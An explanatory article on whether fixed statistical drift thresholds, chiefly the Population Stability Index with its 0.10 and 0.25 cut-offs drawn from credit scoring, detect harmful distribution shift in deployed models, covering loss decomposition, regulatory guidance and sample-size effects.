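# Do fixed statistical drift thresholds catch harmful shift in deployed AI?

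## What is drift, and when does it do harm?

Drift, also called distribution shift, is any difference in distribution between the data a team used to build or approve a machine-learning model (the reference sample) and the data the model now receives (the current sample). A distribution is how often each value or combination of values occurs. For example, 20% of a lender's applicants might be self-employed, and 3% might be both self-employed and under 25. If those shares change, the data have drifted, whether or not the change does harm.

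Organisations watch for drift because the accuracy they measured before launch holds only for data of the same kind. Many compare each input variable's recent distribution with its old one, compute a statistic for the difference, and raise an alarm when the statistic crosses a fixed threshold. Inconsistent terminology has made it harder to settle whether such alarms pick out the changes that damage the model. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) found researchers using different terms for one kind of change and one term for different kinds. For example, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) uses "concept drift" for any change in the distribution that generates the data, but notes that others reserve it for a change in the relation between inputs and answers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*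 (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, still describes the field's common terminology as nascent and lists detecting drift among the field's challenges.

### Two ways for expected loss to rise

Take a lender's model that predicts whether an applicant will repay. Each case has a label, meaning the correct answer or true outcome, and a loss, a number for how bad the prediction was in light of the label. In the simplest version the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The expected loss, which statisticians call the risk, is the average over all the cases the model meets. One can take that average in two steps. First average the loss among applicants who share the same input x, and call the result L(x). Then average L(x) over all inputs, giving each x a weight equal to its share of applicants, p(x):

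R = Σ p(x) L(x)

L(x) depends on the model's output for x and on how often applicants of that type repay. Unless someone retrains the model, its output for x stays the same, so L(x) can change only if the correct answers change. Any other rise in R must come from a change in p(x). Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. Concept shift is a change in the correct answer for a given input, which for a loan means a change in the chance that a given type of applicant repays.

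Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write the total change from the reference data (0) to the current data (1) as a sum of two terms:

R₁ − R₀ = Σ [p₁(x) − p₀(x)] L₀(x) + Σ p₁(x) [L₁(x) − L₀(x)]

The first term is the effect of covariate shift and the second is the effect of concept shift, which Singh and colleagues call outcome shift. For example, suppose 80% of the reference applicants are salaried and 20% are self-employed, and the model's error rate is 5% for the salaried and 15% for the self-employed. Expected loss is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07. An advertising campaign then changes the mix to half and half, which raises the loss to 0.10 if the error rates stay the same. Next, a recession raises the error rate for the self-employed to 25%, and the loss becomes 0.15. The covariate term is 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03, and the concept term is 0.15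 − 0.10 = 0.05.

The 0.03 is the share of applicants that moved (30%) times the gap between the two error rates (10 points). If the model had made errors at the same rate on both groups, no change in the mix would have raised the loss. With the actual error rates, a move towards salaried applicants would have lowered it. In general, the covariate term cannot exceed the share that moved times the gap between the highest and lowest L₀(x), so a small enough change in the full distribution of inputs limits the harm from this term. Such a change does not limit the concept term, because L(x) can rise even while the inputs stay exactly the same.

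The split depends on the formula's convention of changing the mix first and the answers second. If the order is reversed, so that the recession hits the old 80/20 mix, the recession accounts for 0.02 and the campaign for 0.06 of the same 0.08 total. In practice, nobody knows the old error rate for a kind of applicant who never used to apply. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) deals with this by using an intermediate distribution of inputs, so that part of the change in mix is measured with the old answers and part with the new, and acknowledges that the line between those parts can be somewhat arbitrary. The two terms are best read as two ways loss can rise, and less as exact measures of how much each cause contributed.

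Concept shift is common in lending. Upstart, an online lender, publishes an index of how much the economy has raised or lowered default rates on its loans, after controlling for borrower and loan characteristics. Upstart (2026) put the index at 1.53 on November 3, 2026, which means defaults were 53% above the long-run average by this measure. This is the company's own estimate, based on its personal loans, and Upstart calibrates its models to current conditions. A lender that did not would see unexpected losses on applications that looked the same as before. In the formula, the economy's effect appears as changed answers for the same x, even if the economy is treated as an input the model lacks. Bayram and colleagues classify such unrecorded causes separately, as "hidden context".

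Label shift occurs when the share of each outcome changes but cases with a given outcome look the same as before. For example, a disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same. This medical setting motivated *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018).

### When a shift counts as harmful

Since loss can rise a little, a lot or not at all, "harmful" needs a number. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful when

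R₁ > R₀ + ε

where ε is a tolerance that somebody has stated in advance. With a tolerance of 0.02, the advertising campaign above is harmful on its own. With a tolerance of 0.05 it is benign, and only the campaign and the recession together cross the line. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a relative version (loss up by some percentage of R₀) and a plain floor, such as accuracy below 80%.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, apply the tolerance to the running average of the loss since deployment. A model whose loss stayed at 0.07 for eleven months and then jumped to 0.15 would therefore run for four months at the higher loss before its running average passed 0.09.

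The data don't determine the tolerance or the loss function. If a recession raises every applicant's chance of default by half, the ranking of applicants stays the same, and a lender who uses only the ranking may lose little. But a lender who sets interest rates from the predicted probabilities will underprice every loan. Averages can also mislead. Singh and colleagues imagine a hospital readmission model that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% accurate in another. That difference may be trivial overall and still hide a serious drop for some group of patients, so their method checks subgroups. An expert chooses the minimum subgroup size and the minimum drop to look for, because alarms about negligible shifts lead to alarm fatigue.

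With a tolerance in place, a loan model can be in any of four situations:

| | Loss stays within tolerance | Loss rises beyond tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs do not shift** | This spring's applicants resemble last spring's and repay as they did. | The same sorts of people apply, but layoffs cause many more of them to default. |
| **Inputs shift** | More people apply by phone and fewer at a branch; the model is equally accurate on both. | The lender starts advertising to the self-employed, on whom the model errs three times as often. |

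The rows cover drift in the inputs alone. If they also covered the labels, the top right cell (harm without drift) would be empty, because the same joint distribution and the same model give the same expected loss.

Podkopaev and Ramdas give a simple geometric case of shift without harm. Points that were evenly spread over a square become concentrated towards one corner, but the curved boundary between the two classes doesn't move, so a model that separated the classes well still does. Real cases can be harder to classify, as in an example from *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023), a study of credit scorecards. A scorecard treats customers with more than two credit enquiries in the last two months as high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks the whole population for marketing purposes, so every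 customer gains an enquiry. The study presents this as a disturbance in measurement with no true effect on the model's accuracy. That looks wrong by the formula, because a customer who had two enquiries now has three and gets a worse score, but repays exactly as before. Three enquiries no longer indicate the same risk, so the model's error can grow.

### Why anyone watches the inputs

If harm is a rise in expected loss, measuring it directly requires labels. A bank usually counts a customer as in default after three missed payments in a 12-month cycle. If it takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default probability of 5%, it must wait until the 12 months are over to compare the actual number of defaults with the expected five, as du Pisanie and colleagues explain. If the two numbers are far apart, either customers with given attributes have become more or less risky, or the mix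 of attributes has changed. Banks can check the mix immediately, so they do that while they wait.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay between a decision and its label at 12 to 36 months for loans and 30 to 180 days for fraud. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this delay the "blind period" and gives a range of months to years for insurance claims and possibly years for clinical predictions.

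*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows that delayed labels can slow or prevent an alarm based on model performance. The simulated model predicted whether people would seek mental-health treatment, and its precision (the share of its positive predictions that were right) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. An alarm set to trigger on a drop of more than 5% went off soon after the decline began when labels arrived instantly, and several steps later when they took a week. With a delay of a year, it never went off. That result partly reflects the length of the simulation, since a year was 219 steps and the run ended sooner, but a real model can also do harm and be retired before its labels arrive.

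Labels may also be expensive to obtain or require a person's judgement, as Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) point out about medicine in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. Some labels never arrive, because the decision prevents the outcome. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) examines a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. Nobody knows whether the other 5,780 applicants would have defaulted, and they aren't a random sample, because the bank rejected the people it judged most likely to default.

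More records of the same kind do not fill such a gap. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which only a quarter of all cases have labels, half of them zeros and half ones. A rule that always predicts zero has an overall error rate of 12.5% if every hidden label is a zero and 87.5% if every hidden label is a one, but the available records are identical in both cases.

So teams monitor the data they have. US bank regulators allow for both data monitoring and checks against outcomes. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, uses "outcomes analysis" to mean comparing a model's outputs with what really happened. It describes ongoing monitoring more broadly, as evaluating whether a model performs as expected given possible changes in clients, products or market conditions. Monitoring data is a weak substitute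 for checking outcomes because, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) state in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, a shift in the data does not indicate how the model is affected. The same observed shift can come from a change in the population or a fault in the pipeline that prepares the inputs.

Teams can monitor for drift in three ways. Univariate input monitoring checks each input variable separately for a change in distribution. Its best-known statistic is the Population Stability Index (PSI), with conventional thresholds of 0.10 and 0.25. Performance-based monitoring tracks the model's error, either measured with labels or estimated without them. Representation-based monitoring compares distributions of something the model computes from its inputs, such as outputs, internal activations or embeddings (the lists of numbers into which it converts each input).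 Teams can also use all three on language models, where the aim is to catch behaviour-relevant shift, meaning a change in the inputs or context that alters how often the outputs are wrong or unsafe.

### Two ways to score an alarm

A false alarm is an alarm raised when the change being monitored did not happen, and a missed detection is a failure to raise one when it did. What counts as either error depends on whether the monitor is meant to detect a shift in the distribution or a decline in the model's performance. The same monitor can score very well on the first and poorly on the second.

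In a hypothetical example, a monitor checks a loan model once a month for 40 months. The inputs drift in 20 of those months. The model gets harmfully worse in 8 months, 5 of which also have drift. The monitor raises an alarm in 18 of the 20 months with drift, including all 5 harmful ones, and in 1 harmless month without drift. If its purpose is to detect harm, it catches 5 of the 8 harmful months and gives false alarms in 14 of the 32 harmless ones.

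Much of the disagreement about drift monitoring comes from mixing the score for detecting drift with the score for detecting harm. Hinder and colleagues want to detect the drift itself, since a factory operator needs to know that a sensor is failing or a process has changed even if no model's performance has dropped yet. Hinder and colleagues also argue that the link between a model's loss and drift is too vague for loss to serve as a general drift detector. Podkopaev and Ramdas want alarms only for harm, because needless ones cause delay and raise the cost of running the model. Both positions are reasonable for their intended uses. Someone deciding whether to withdraw or retrain a lending model needs the score for harm, and a high detection rate for drift is weak evidence about that score.

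A single paper can use both scores. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) propose a label-free alarm for a family of pre-trained models for tabular data. In their experiments, they count an alarm on a benign shift as false, so they score against harm. But their mathematical limit on false alarms covers only batches whose inputs come from the same distribution as before, so it doesn't limit how often the alarm goes off when the inputs have shifted and the model still works well.

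## Where did the 0.10 and 0.25 lines come from?

The lines come from consumer lending, where they were used to monitor credit scorecards. A scorecard is a points system for estimating the chance that a borrower will default. The lender sorts each attribute of an applicant, such as income or number of credit cards, into one of a few groups, each worth a number of points. The points add up to a credit score, which the scorecard converts into a probability of default. To build a scorecard, as du Pisanie and colleagues describe, analysts collect past applications with known outcomes. They group the values of each attribute so that people in the same group default at similar rates, then fit a logistic regression (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes) to find how much each attribute should count.

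When a lender starts using a scorecard, the data behind it are already old. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the US national bank supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), explains that developers analyse applicants from two to three years before launch. After launch, it can take another 18 to 24 months to see whether new borrowers are creditworthy.

The bulletin therefore asked banks for "back-end" reports, which measured how the loans turned out, and "front-end" reports, which measured changes in the people applying. Front-end reports could give early warning that the model was deteriorating. One of them, population stability analysis, compared the actual distribution of scores with the expected one.

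Two cases in the bulletin show why a bank needed both. In the first, a bank sends a credit offer to people within a range of scores, and those with weaker scores accept much more often than expected, while those with stronger scores accept much less often. Losses exceed the forecast, even though borrowers at each score repay almost exactly as predicted. This is covariate shift, and comparing scores can reveal it before anyone defaults. In the second case, a lender used to have 60 good accounts for every bad one at a score of 200, and now has 30. This is concept shift, and only the back-end reports reliably show it.

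### A formula for the gap between two distributions

The PSI reduces the front-end comparison to one number. Divide the scores into bands, and let qᵢ be the share of the reference sample in band i and pᵢ the share of the current sample. Then

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

A band's two factors are both positive if its share has grown and both negative if it has shrunk, so any change adds a positive amount to PSI. Gains in one band therefore can't cancel losses in another, and PSI is zero only when all the shares match.

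Statisticians knew this quantity long before lenders did, as the Jeffreys divergence. It is built from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another by averaging the log of the ratio between them:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This measure depends on the direction of the comparison, because the average uses the shares in p as weights. Adding the divergence in the other direction removes the asymmetry:

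D(p‖q) + D(q‖p) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) − Σ qᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The minus sign appears because ln(qᵢ / pᵢ) is −ln(pᵢ / qᵢ). The right-hand side is the PSI.

Burakov and Sudjianto (2026) point out in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* that Information Value, lenders' usual measure of how well a variable separates good borrowers from bad ones, uses the same formula. It is the Jeffreys divergence between the two groups of borrowers instead of between two samples. Its conventional thresholds are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30.

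One of the small portfolios in *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) can serve as a worked example of PSI. The paper uses anonymised data from a large South African financial company. The portfolio has 50 borrowers in five risk bands. If nothing had changed, each band would hold 10.

| Band | Expected | Observed | pᵢ − qᵢ | ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
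| 1 | 10 | 2 | −0.16 | −1.609 | 0.2575 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | −0.02 | −0.105 | 0.0021 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | +0.04 | 0.182 | 0.0073 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 | +0.06 | 0.262 | 0.0157 |
| 5 | 10 | 14 | +0.08 | 0.336 | 0.0269 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 0 | | 0.3096 |

PSI is 0.31, above the 0.25 threshold for action. The first band accounts for 83% of it. If one borrower moved from the second band to the first, making the counts 3, 8, 12, 13 and 14, PSI would be 0.23 and the portfolio would drop into the middle category.

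The logarithm causes this sensitivity, since it grows without limit as a band empties. PSI is infinite if a band is empty in either sample, as du Pisanie and colleagues note. Potgieter and colleagues avoid this with a formula that skips any band with no current borrowers, but then emptying a band can lower PSI. If the last two borrowers in band 1 moved to band 2, band 1 would contribute nothing and PSI would fall to 0.05, well inside the "stable" range.

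A given PSI doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of movement either. In the table, the bands that shrank lost 9 of the 50 borrowers between them, or 18%. Suppose instead that equal-sized bands all change by the same amount, half growing and half shrinking. PSI then reaches 0.10 when about 16% of the population has moved and 0.25 when about 24% has. So a shift of 18% can produce a PSI just above 0.10 or well above 0.25, depending on how evenly it is spread.

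### From an example in a book to an industry convention

Potgieter and colleagues trace the index's name and cut-offs to E. M. Lewis's 1994 book *Introduction to Credit Scoring*, the earliest reference to it they found. Lewis suggested the cut-offs in an example. Below 0.10, the current population resembles the original one and the lender doesn't need to act. Between 0.10 and 0.25, someone should look for the source of the difference. Above 0.25, either the incoming population or the lender's policies have changed substantially, and the lender may have to rebuild the model.

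Lewis's book advised that a user who finds the two distributions of scores "close together" can be confident that the population hasn't changed. It did not frame this as a statistical test or state a hypothesis that would make "close" precise, although Potgieter and colleagues note that the large-sample distribution of the statistic was well established. They also considered whether Lewis might have chosen 0.10 and 0.25 because they match particular degrees of discrepancy. They worked out the smallest and largest deviations that could produce each value, and found that even a small deviation can produce a large PSI. Neither number therefore has a known derivation.

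Two widely read textbooks, *Credit Scoring and its Applications* by Thomas, Edelman and Crook (2002) and *Intelligent Credit Scoring* by Siddiqi (2017), repeat the numbers anyway, while alluding to their arbitrariness. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, observed that people were using the benchmarks "without reference to Type I or Type II error rates", the rates of false alarms and missed drift. The thresholds also stay the same for every sample size, even though sample size affects those error rates.

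*The Applied Use of Population Stability Index (PSI) in SAS® Enterprise Miner™* (Pruitt, 2010) describes how PREMIER Bankcard, a credit card company in South Dakota, adopted the index. In 2009, visiting Federal Reserve auditors asked the company how it checked that the components of its models remained stable. A colleague of Pruitt's, who had found the cut-offs through his own research, asked an instructor at SAS, the statistical software company, for help. Dan Kelly of SAS supplied sample code and wrote that he used 10 bands "just because I like the word 'decile'". He said the cut-offs "sound like what I usually hear", and that any cut-off that seemed reasonable for similar statistics, such as Information Value, was probably reasonable for PSI.

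Pruitt recommends weaker action than Lewis did for the same bands. Lewis advised investigating a shift in the middle band and possibly rebuilding the model in the top band. Pruitt lists the middle band as "still no action required" and advises further investigation only in the top band.

Pruitt's own data show that a distribution can change noticeably and stay far below the 0.10 line. Each of the two samples has about three million records, divided into ten bands that held 10% each in the older sample. In the newer one, two neighbouring bands have fallen to just under 8%, a drop of about a fifth. The published shares give a PSI of roughly 0.013, even though a change this size in samples this large is very unlikely to be chance.

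### The bands in current tools

According to *What Is Population Stability Index (PSI)?*, a page by Arize, which sells monitoring software, credit risk and marketing teams popularised PSI for reporting on score stability, and machine-learning engineers now reuse it for drift in features (a model's input variables). Kelly noted in 2009 that most people seemed to apply PSI to scores, but that nothing prevented them from testing individual attributes too. Current products test individual attributes by default.

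The lines vary from one product to another. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* treats 0.1 as a moderate difference and 0.2, rather than Lewis's 0.25, as a severe one. The portfolio with a PSI of 0.23 would therefore call for a look under Lewis's bands but count as severe drift under Minitab's. Minitab also advises users to investigate how drift affects the model's performance and to consider changing the thresholds based on how well they correspond to it. This sensible advice implies that the defaults have no established connection to performance in any particular application.

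DataRobot's *Data Drift tab* describes a more elaborate system with a single default PSI threshold of 0.15. By default, the system tracks up to 25 features and plots each one's PSI against its importance to the model. Above the threshold, important features turn red, which tells users to investigate immediately, and less important ones turn yellow, which tells them to monitor closely. This partly separates drift that could do harm from drift that probably won't. But DataRobot calculates importance from the training data, so the score can't show whether the model is making more errors on the cases it now receives.

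DataRobot has also extended the comparison to new kinds of data. A numeric feature gets ten bins for the range of the training data, two more for values above and below that range, and one for missing values. For text, the software takes the 1,000 most frequent words in the training data and compares the fraction of rows containing each word in the training data with the fraction in current data. One row can contain many of these words, so the fractions don't add up to 100%, as the shares of a population divided into bands would. There is therefore little reason to expect a line chosen for credit scores to mean the same thing for text.

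### What supervisors ask for

The 1997 bulletin from the OCC, a bank supervisor, names population stability analysis, but its passage on monitoring reports gives no cut-off. According to that passage, reports should be far enough apart for the bank to gather a statistically valid sample, which could mean monthly or quarterly at a high-volume bank and every 6 to 12 months, or less often, at a small one.

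The best-known US guidance on model risk was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter from 2011. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the revised guidance, SR 26-2. The same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the 1997 bulletin.

The new guidance sets no PSI number in its sections on validation and monitoring. It refers to "established performance thresholds", which are the bank's own and apply when it compares predictions with real outcomes. If results persistently fall outside them, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for not complying with it, but they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.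 The guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, though the OCC says the agencies plan to request information on banks' use of them.

In Europe, large banks need permission from the European Central Bank (ECB) to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. In the June 2026 version of its guide to internal models, the ECB (2026) explains how it interprets the EU rules on these models. The ECB does not claim that the guide goes beyond existing law, and banks may depart from what it describes as best practice if they comply in another way. In its *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019), the ECB asks banks to run a common set of statistical tests on their credit risk models so that supervisors can compare them. These instructions are not legally binding either, and the ECB acknowledges in them that statistical tests have limitations,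 particularly with small samples. Neither document could by itself make a PSI value a legal limit.

Supervisors can still encourage use of the index without prescribing cut-offs. Yurdakul mentions a Federal Reserve audit as one possible consequence of a high PSI. A bank that expects examiners to ask about stability has good reason to choose a measure they will recognise and the cut-offs that everyone else uses.

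### What the original setting supplied

Lewis's bands may have worked tolerably well in a lending department, because several features of that setting made up for their crudeness:

- **A single score.** The score combines the applicant's attributes according to their weight in the model, so a change in an attribute that barely affects the prediction barely moves it. PSI on each raw input loses this weighting, and a dashboard with 25 inputs also has 25 chances to raise an alarm. In the terms of the previous section, the original practice was closer to representation-based monitoring, since it watched the model's output.
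- **A few bands.** Lenders typically used 10 or 20 for the score. Within the scorecard, each attribute also had a small number of groups, chosen for their relation to default. Someone whose income rose without leaving its group kept the same score. Bins that simply divide a raw input into tenths needn't have any relation to what the model does with it.
- **A stable product.** The OCC wanted banks to use a scorecard only for the products and loan sizes it was built for. Its example of a questionable practice was scoring applicants for $1 million loans with a model developed for business loans below $250,000. A bank entering a new market could borrow an existing model temporarily, but was supposed to analyse how well it fitted the new population before launch or soon after, for instance within three months.
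- **An analyst who investigates.** At PREMIER, a score above 0.25 led to a PSI check on each of its components and then to a search for the cause. Pruitt's candidates include an undetected data error, an economic shock, and a change in how the company records household income, from an exact figure to a range.

The analyst probably mattered most, because each of Pruitt's possible causes calls for a different response: repairing the data, checking whether borrowers still repay as predicted, or adapting the model to the new format. The OCC also recommended that banks keep a log of events relevant to lending, so that they could identify changes in their own strategy that might have affected the model. It said many banks didn't keep one, and its examiners had found staff at some banks too poorly trained to monitor their models effectively.

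## How often do the fixed bands give the wrong answer?

Two samples from the same population almost never have identical shares in every bin. If a lender draws 100 old applications and 100 new ones from an unchanged pool, one bin might hold 8 of the old and 13 of the new by chance, and PSI counts that difference along with any real one. How much chance adds to PSI depends on the number of cases and the number of bins, but Lewis's rule doesn't account for either. As a result, the fixed bands give false alarms about drift when there are few cases and miss real drift when there are many.

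### How large PSI gets when nothing has changed

Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo, who supervised Yurdakul's thesis, worked out how PSI depends on sample size. Let n be the number of cases in the reference sample, m the number in the current sample and B the number of bins. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, gives their result as follows. If both samples come from the same distribution, then as they grow,

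nm/(n + m) × PSI → χ² with B − 1 degrees of freedom

When nothing has changed, the population stability index (PSI) averages about (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m), where B is the number of bins and n and m are the two sample sizes. This is because PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) then approximately follows a chi-square (χ²) distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, and the average of a chi-square distribution equals its degrees of freedom.

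A short derivation shows where this comes from. Call the true share of bin i πᵢ. The observed shares pᵢ and qᵢ both fall near πᵢ, so ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) is close to (pᵢ − qᵢ)/πᵢ, and

PSI ≈ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / πᵢ

The difference pᵢ − qᵢ averages zero, and its variance is πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by πᵢ and adding up the bins gives

average PSI ≈ Σ (1 − πᵢ)(1/n + 1/m) = (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m)

since the πᵢ add up to 1. With ten bins and 100 cases on each side, that is 9 × 0.02 = 0.18. An unchanged variable will therefore usually land in the band that calls for a look.

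The same law gives the 5% critical value, which PSI exceeds in 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed. For ten bins, this value is 16.9 × (1/n + 1/m). The table shows the results for two samples of equal size from an unchanged population.

| Cases in each sample | Average PSI | 5% critical value | Chance of passing 0.10 | Chance of passing 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 83% | 19% |
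| 200 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 35% | 0.3% |
| 500 | 0.036 | 0.068 | 0.3% | practically zero |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 100,000 | 0.00018 | 0.00034 | practically zero | practically zero |

The 0.10 PSI threshold matches a 5% test only when each sample has about 340 cases, and the 0.25 threshold only when each has about 135. At 100,000 cases per sample, the 0.10 threshold is roughly 300 times the test's critical value. With a fixed number of bins and no drift, PSI tends to fall as the samples grow. If there is real drift, it settles towards the value for the two full populations. Minitab, however, tells users that PSI tends to increase with sample size, so larger thresholds may suit larger samples.

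The law is a large-sample approximation, but it is fairly accurate at moderate sizes. In Ba's simulations with five bins, a test at the 5% level gave false alarms in 5.8% of comparisons with 100 cases per side and 5.1% with 500. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, recommend at least 400 cases in the smaller sample and at least 5 expected cases in every bin, or 10 to be careful. The law also assumes that cases are independent, but a thousand records from 100 customers may carry little more information than 100 records would.

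### Whether the reference is itself a sample

If the reference sample is so large that its shares are practically exact, the 1/n term disappears and the average PSI falls to (B − 1)/m. Many published checks assume a fixed reference of this kind. Ba calculates that applying the fixed-reference formula to two samples of equal size, with five bins, raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

The mix-up occurs in the literature too. Karasan and Hekimoğlu simulated 10,000 pairs of samples with ten bins and 500 cases on each side, and reported an average PSI of 0.0183 against a theoretical 0.0180. But their own formula gives 9 × (1/500 + 1/500) = 0.036 here. The published figure of about 0.018 is what a fixed reference would give.

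The choice can change whether a portfolio passes. The South African portfolio of 50 borrowers in the previous section had a PSI of 0.31, above Lewis's action threshold. Potgieter and colleagues also tested it against critical values for two samples of 50, and it passed because the 10% critical value is 0.311. If the expected ten borrowers per band came from a very large population, the 1% critical value would be about 0.27, and the same portfolio would clearly fail. To tell which result is right, a bank needs to know how much data the expected shares were based on, as well as the PSI.

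### Small portfolios and large ones

Potgieter and colleagues measured how often the 0.25 line would order a rebuild of the model. They treated the reference shares as fixed and equal, drew a million simulated portfolios for each setting, and compared an unchanged population with one whose true divergence from the reference was 0.1. These are the results for ten bins:

| Borrowers | PSI of 0.25 or more, no shift | PSI of 0.25 or more, true divergence 0.1 |
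|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

Almost a quarter of unchanged portfolios with 50 borrowers would trigger a rebuild. Portfolios this small occur in practice, and Potgieter and colleagues point to disclosures by three large South African banks that include portfolios of fewer than 100 borrowers. Using five bins instead of ten cuts the false alarm rate at 50 borrowers to 2.3%.

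How to read the right-hand column depends on what the 0.25 threshold is for. If it marks the smallest change worth a rebuild, the larger sample gives the better answer and the alarms at 50 borrowers are the mistake, because the true divergence is only 0.10. Potgieter and colleagues instead count the near-absence of alarms at 500 borrowers as a failure to react to a moderate shift. Sampling noise adds about 0.18 to PSI in a portfolio of 50, which lifts a true 0.10 to around 0.28. At 500 borrowers it adds only about 0.02, so PSI averages about 0.12, in the band where Lewis advised investigation.

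False alarms disappear at the sample sizes common in retail lending. Du Pisanie and Visagie (2020), in *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, ran a million simulations at each of four sizes from 1,000 to 1,000,000, again with ten equal bands and a fixed reference. With no shift, PSI never reached 0.10.

The fixed bands can miss or almost miss large changes in part of a portfolio. In one real portfolio that Potgieter and colleagues examined, 10,000 borrowers fell into 20 categories with an expected 500 in each. Two categories had shrunk to 150 and 170, yet PSI was only 0.106, barely inside the middle band. In another portfolio of that size, two categories had lost 22% of their expected borrowers and two had gained 20%. PSI was 0.015, which counts as stable under Lewis's bands even though it is about twice the 1% critical value for two samples of 10,000.

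### The bands as a minimum size of change

The best defence of fixed bands is that few monitoring teams want to know whether a population has changed at all, which is what a significance test checks. With enough data, a test nearly always finds a change, because real populations are never exactly the same twice. Du Pisanie and Visagie give an example with 100,000 applicants, where one bin holds 9.5% of them instead of 10% and another holds 10.5%. A PSI test at the 5% level flags this shift 99.99% of the time, although most practitioners would call such a population stable. The PSI is about 0.0005, so the fixed bands sensibly classify the population as stable.

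A constant threshold makes sense if PSI is treated as an effect size, which measures how big a change is rather than how sure one can be of it. The divergence between two full populations doesn't depend on sample size. Du Pisanie and colleagues therefore see some merit in both rules of thumb and critical values, while noting that critics have attacked both.

When the mean of a normally distributed variable moves and its spread stays the same, the divergence before binning equals the square of the shift measured in standard deviations. A PSI of 0.10 therefore corresponds to a shift of about 0.32 standard deviations, and a PSI of 0.25 to a shift of 0.5. Binning loses some detail, so the shift needed to reach these values in practice is slightly larger.

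Karasan and Hekimoğlu tested a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, for which the divergence is at most 0.0625. A PSI test calibrated to sample size detected it 32% of the time with 200 cases per side and 96% of the time with 1,000. With 1,000 per side, the same variable would usually fall in the "stable" range of the fixed bands. That is a missed detection only if the team wanted to know about shifts of that size.

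In *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) defend the fixed bands with US cancer registry data on roughly 240,000 to 310,000 patients a year. They compared the age, sex and cancer types of patients in different years. Chi-square tests found significant differences in most comparisons, even though a standard measure of effect size never exceeded 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. They argue that PSI did better because it stayed low between neighbouring years and rose sharply between 2000 and recent years. The highest PSI was 2.96, from comparing the ages of patients in 2000 and 2016.

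That value is 100 times too large because Lu and colleagues put percentages into the PSI formula instead of proportions, so a change from 11.41% to 13.91% entered as 2.5 instead of 0.025. The correct value is about 0.03, which falls in the "no change" band. If the other scores were calculated the same way, none comes near 0.10 once corrected. Yet the share of patients in their sixties had risen from 25% to 30%, which an epidemiologist might well care about. The mistake doesn't affect the general case for measuring the size of a shift in large samples, but the example no longer supports 0.10 and 0.25 as the right thresholds.

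One remaining problem with the effect-size reading is that the bands apply to the PSI a team calculates, which in small samples is mostly sampling noise. To judge whether the true change exceeds 0.25, the team has to allow for the PSI expected from sampling alone, (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m), and for the scatter around it. Statisticians have proposed replacement statistics that account for both a tolerance and the sample size.

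The other problem is that the size of a change in distribution doesn't determine how much harm it does. In the first section's example, the lender's model errs on 5% of salaried applicants and 15% of self-employed ones. If the self-employed share rises from 20% to 32%, PSI on employment type is 0.08, which counts as stable, and expected loss rises by 0.012. If the model erred on 35% of self-employed applicants, the same "stable" shift would raise loss by 0.036. If it were equally accurate on both groups, a rise in the self-employed share from 20% to 50% would give a PSI of 0.42 but no extra loss. Changing the sample size can't remove these errors, because the bands don't measure harm.

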